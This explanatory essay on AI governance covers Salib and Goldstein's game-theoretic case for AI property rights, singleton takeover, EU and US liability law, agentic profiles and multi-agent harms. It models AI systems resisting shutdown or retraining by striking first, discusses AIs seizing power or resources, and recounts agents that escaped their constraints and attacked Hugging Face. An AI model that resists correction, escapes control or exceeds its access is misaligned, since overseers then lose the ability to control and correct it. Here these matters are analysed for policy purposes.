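Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is one of the philosophers behind the Lag-Attack-Defense model. Their argument is about AIs that have goals conflicting with ours, can predict what people will do, and have "moderate power". Such an AI has some chance of escaping human control but could also lose a fight. The argument doesn't require the AI to be conscious.

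A company whose AI only partly shares its goals will want to replace it, since an AI that shares 80 percent of those goals is worth much more than one that shares 40 percent. The courts and the police will back the company. The AI has a reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals after a shutdown. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. A routine software update could start a war between them, because retraining the AI or shutting it down counts as an attack.

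| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans don't attack, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true of humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters, and that order depends on the assumption that striking first is a large advantage.

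Humans and the AI can't avoid conflict by promising not to attack each other, because a side that broke its promise and won would leave no court to enforce it. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't deter it, since it already expects its owner to delete it.

### Why a right not to be deleted is not enough

One remedy is to forbid companies from deleting an AI or changing its goals, while still letting them decide what work it does. In one version of the game, an AI that obeys under these rules gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

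This peace depends on the exact payoffs. If defeating a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, perhaps because attacks did more damage, humans would have 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so there wouldn't be enough for both. The AI would also have reason to doubt that the protection would last, because everything it gained would come at humans' expense.

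### How contracts could change the outcome

Trade can make both humans and AIs better off. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Without an enforceable contract, whoever delivers first risks getting nothing back. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains a payoff of 3 if a court can make both keep the bargain.

A successful attack gains 5,000 but ends the game, while a trade gains each side only 3 but can be repeated. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. The AI would also need property rights, so that nobody could take its earnings, and the right to sue anyone who deliberately damaged it. Corporations already have such rights without being people. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, but they would not grant them a right to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying.

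They leave out the possibility that future gains are worth less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. That seems too optimistic. Suppose that after each trade there is a 0.1 percent chance that trading ends for some unrelated reason. Each side can then expect only about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, so attacking is better however patient the AI is. Trades worth 10 each would solve the problem, so the argument works only if the gains are large as well as numerous.

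Even when trade is worth more than victory, war remains possible, because an AI that expects an attack should still attack first. If lasting trade is worth V and the AI thinks that humans will attack with probability q, it should trade when:

(1 − q) × V > (1 − q) × 5,000 + q × 1,000

| Value of lasting trade to the AI | The AI should trade if it puts the chance of a human attack below |
|---|---|
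| 5,100 | 9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, before any AI is dangerous. People would give up the chance to keep everything a weak AI produces, and this sacrifice would be evidence that they meant to keep the peace.

### What the bargain takes for granted

An AI must have interests that last at least as long as its contracts. The evidence that current models have such interests is mixed. When Zhou and Ackerman promised to fund outcomes that models had ranked highly, the models' work did not improve. A model whose priorities vary from one conversation to the next might also sign a contract that it no longer cared about by the time it had to deliver.

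A court must also be able to enforce the AI's agreements. This is possible only if the AI has assets that the court can find and seize, and cares about losing them.

Finally, it must be hard for either side to win without substantial losses, and people must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer the worry about human labour with comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could perhaps do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal income, so she does better to pay a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers. Robots could do the job better, but controlling them would take chips away from the search.

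This works only if people use little of whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and let humans starve. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people could live on what the AI paid them.

There is some evidence that trade prevents violence between humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who traded a mixture of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Human groups also can't copy themselves or double their abilities within a year, so the comparison with AI is loose.

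### Why the proposal fails against a singleton

A bargain protects people only while an AI could lose something by fighting them. Suppose an AI has a 99 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 1 percent of the world's resources. It can expect to end up with about 98 percent of the resources if it fights, so it has no reason to accept a peace that leaves people with more than 2 percent. If it were certain to win, would lose nothing by fighting, and had no use for human work, it would have no reason to leave people anything. Salib and Goldstein say that rights make no difference against such an AI.

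A singleton would also control the courts, so a contract would bind it only for as long as it wished. If the singleton were a human world government with obedient AI, no AI would have goals of its own to bargain for. The proposal could help before a singleton formed, by giving the strongest AI something to lose, but it couldn't restrain the singleton afterwards.

*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computing power they need to exist, and argues that even a superintelligence would have rational grounds to stay loyal to the agreement. One is that the agreement would protect AIs from each other as well as from people. Protection from other AIs is a good reason for an AI with rivals to stay loyal, but it doesn't apply to a singleton, which has no rivals.

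Salib and Goldstein also suggest that the first human-level AI may be a single actor even if it runs as millions of copies, provided the copies share goals and can coordinate. This would justify treating "AI" as one player in the game. But millions of copies that act as one are also more likely to be able to win outright, and then the rights would be useless.

### Objections to giving AI property

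The most serious objection is that an AI could use its property to buy the means of defeating us. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, their model predicts a war anyway, so in the worst case rights delay it. They accept that the delay could make the war harder to win, and want to attach duties to the rights:

- An AI may not improve its own abilities without human oversight.
- It may not invest in weapons or political influence.
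- It must report how it uses its computing power and give regulators copies of its weights.

An AI that broke these rules could lose money or its permission to trade. The penalty would depend on how much closer the violation brought the AI to uncontrollable power, even if nobody had been hurt yet. People could also prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would make victory less valuable to the AI.

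These duties are aimed at an AI that wants to fight, and they do less to address AIs that keep every contract and slowly come to own most of the economy (see "Critch's production web: loss of human control that no system intends"). If AIs began with 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 20 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 5 percent, they would own half after about 34 years without breaking any law.

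Because AI systems can be copied, one instance might sign a contract and another instance of the same model might break it. Courts would then have to decide whether the two are the same party (see "The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: one actor or many"). Salib and Goldstein leave this question open, though denying AIs a right to unlimited copying, as they propose, would limit the problem. Courts could instead treat a registered account as the party, with its own money and a list of the instances allowed to use it. Courts would then know whom to fine, but the fine might not influence an instance that wasn't on the list.

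Others object that granting AIs rights would reward systems that nobody should build. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post that supports giving AIs more autonomy, concedes that granting rights in response to signs of misalignment looks risky and would probably be very unpopular. Salib and Goldstein agree that a ban on building such systems might be wise if it were feasible, but they doubt it is, and their proposal is for a world where somebody builds them anyway. Rights might even discourage companies from building them, since an owner would earn less from an AI that kept part of its income.

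I find their reply about mistakes less convincing. They say that granting rights too early carries little risk, because people would unite to withdraw them if an AI did something frightening. But an AI that knows its rights could be withdrawn this way has less reason to trust them. If the rights are hard enough to withdraw to keep the peace, granting them is no longer a safe experiment.

A narrower kind of protection might avoid some of this conflict. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that an AI, unlike a person, can go offline without permanent harm, so a temporary shutdown need not violate its rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes to reconcile rights with safety by weighing them against each other and using due process. A hearing before permanent deletion would fit both ideas. It might reassure an AI that behaved well, but an AI that expected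 to lose the hearing would still want to avoid the temporary shutdown.

### AI as a product

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives AI systems no rights or duties of their own. It defines them partly by their autonomy, but most of the duties it imposes depend on what people use a system for. Hiring, for example, is a high-risk use. A company that sells hiring software, the "provider", must assess the software's risks, document it, and design it to keep records and allow human oversight. An employer that uses the software, the "deployer", must follow the instructions, report serious incidents and assign competent people to supervise it.

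A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

The AI Act sets rules for companies, but victims seek compensation mainly under other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, counts software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

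Product law works well for AI that people buy and use for a known purpose, but less well when the danger arises before the AI is for sale. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market.

Some US states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI, the status that lets a person or company hold legal rights and duties. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also cover animals and parts of nature. A more detailed bill in Ohio, House Bill 469, would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Developers, manufacturers and owners would have to prioritise safety, and users could be liable. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus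 Claggett, wants to keep humans in control of machines, according to Fox News.

The bill is not law. The Ohio House of Representatives lists committee hearings in October and November 2025, and its page *House Bill 469* showed the bill still in committee in April 2026.

Salib and Goldstein's argument never assumes that AI can feel anything, so Ohio's declaration that AI is nonsentient doesn't rebut it. The ban on AI owning property matters more, because it rules out the trade that is supposed to keep the peace under their proposal. They accept that this does little harm while people can easily control AI. It would matter once an AI had a real chance of escaping, and by then legislators might not have time to repeal the ban.

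The ban also has an advantage they may underrate. An AI that can't own a company or a bank account has to work through people, who can refuse. But people can be paid to cooperate, and an owner who follows an AI's advice on every decision may satisfy the law while the AI runs the business.

### Regulating by degree of agency

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) offer a way to treat AI systems differently from one another without deciding whether any of them is a person. They rate each system on autonomy, efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality, which together form its "agentic profile". A self-driving taxi, for example, has high autonomy and can affect the physical world, but it can do only one job.

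They did not rate the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident, but a rough profile of the message board's main coordinator might look like this:

| Dimension | The coordinator in July 2026 | What a regulator might require |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | High. It worked without step-by-step human direction. | A person who can stop it quickly |
| **Efficacy** | High online. Agents with similar access broke into a real company's systems. | Strict limits on network access |
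| **Goal complexity** | High. It divided the aim of passing a test into hundreds of assignments for other agents. | Checks on its intermediate aims as well as its task |
| **Generality** | High. Its underlying model could do many kinds of work. | Tests outside the task it was running |

The same model would score much lower on autonomy and efficacy in a chat window with no tools. A regulator should therefore rate each use of a model as well as the model itself. The rating also has to reflect what the system can reach in practice. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents, so a profile based on its plans would have greatly understated their efficacy.

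The law would also have to define autonomy. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, finds that many researchers rely on a textbook definition by Russell and Norvig, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it depends on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. A drone that followed fixed rules unsupervised for a month would have little autonomy under this definition. For most safety rules, whether a person could intervene matters more than autonomy in this sense.

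*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, argues for an upper limit on the autonomy of AI agents. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They argue that the risks to people increase as users give up control, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control.

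Many coding agents already write and run their own code, so whether an agent meets the definition depends on its constraints. A year and a half after the paper, OpenAI's agents broke through their constraints and attacked the company where Mitchell and her colleagues had written it. A ban on designing agents without constraints would not have covered this, because OpenAI had intended to constrain its agents. The rule would have to require evidence that the constraints work, for example from outside testers who try to break them. It would also have to withstand the commercial pressure that Gwern describes.

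A clear advantage of limiting autonomy over Salib and Goldstein's plan is that it doesn't require anyone to know what an AI wants. Their bargain would be unnecessary if the limit succeeded everywhere, but if one developer ignored it and built a dangerous agent, the rest of the world might still need something to offer that agent.

### When no single agent is at fault

Suppose twenty hospitals use AI purchasing agents from different suppliers. A delivery of an antibiotic is late, and every agent sensibly orders two months' supply instead of one. The manufacturer has only enough to give each hospital one month's supply. It fills the first ten orders, the other ten hospitals get nothing, and a patient in one of them dies.

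| Approach | Who might be liable | Why the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **AI as a rights-holder** | The agents, if they own property and the law gives them duties | Each can argue that its own order was reasonable. |
| **AI as a product** | The suppliers, or the hospitals that use the agents | Each agent worked as its instructions promised, so there may be no defect. |
| **Agentic profiles** | Whoever broke the rules for that kind of agent | Each agent has a narrow task and may meet every rule. |
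| **No full autonomy** | The people who approved the orders | Each pharmacist saw only one sensible order. |

Salib and Goldstein's game treats all AIs as one player, so it can't settle the case. Agentic profiles have a similar gap because none of their four dimensions measures how agents affect one another. A regulator could add a rating for how many similar agents are in a market and how quickly they react to the same news.

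Compensating people for the shortage is easier than preventing it. The United States pays people injured by certain vaccines from a fund supported by a tax on each dose, and they don't have to prove the manufacturer was at fault. A small fee on every automated order could pay for a similar fund. To prevent the shortage, someone would have to see all twenty orders together and have the power to limit them.
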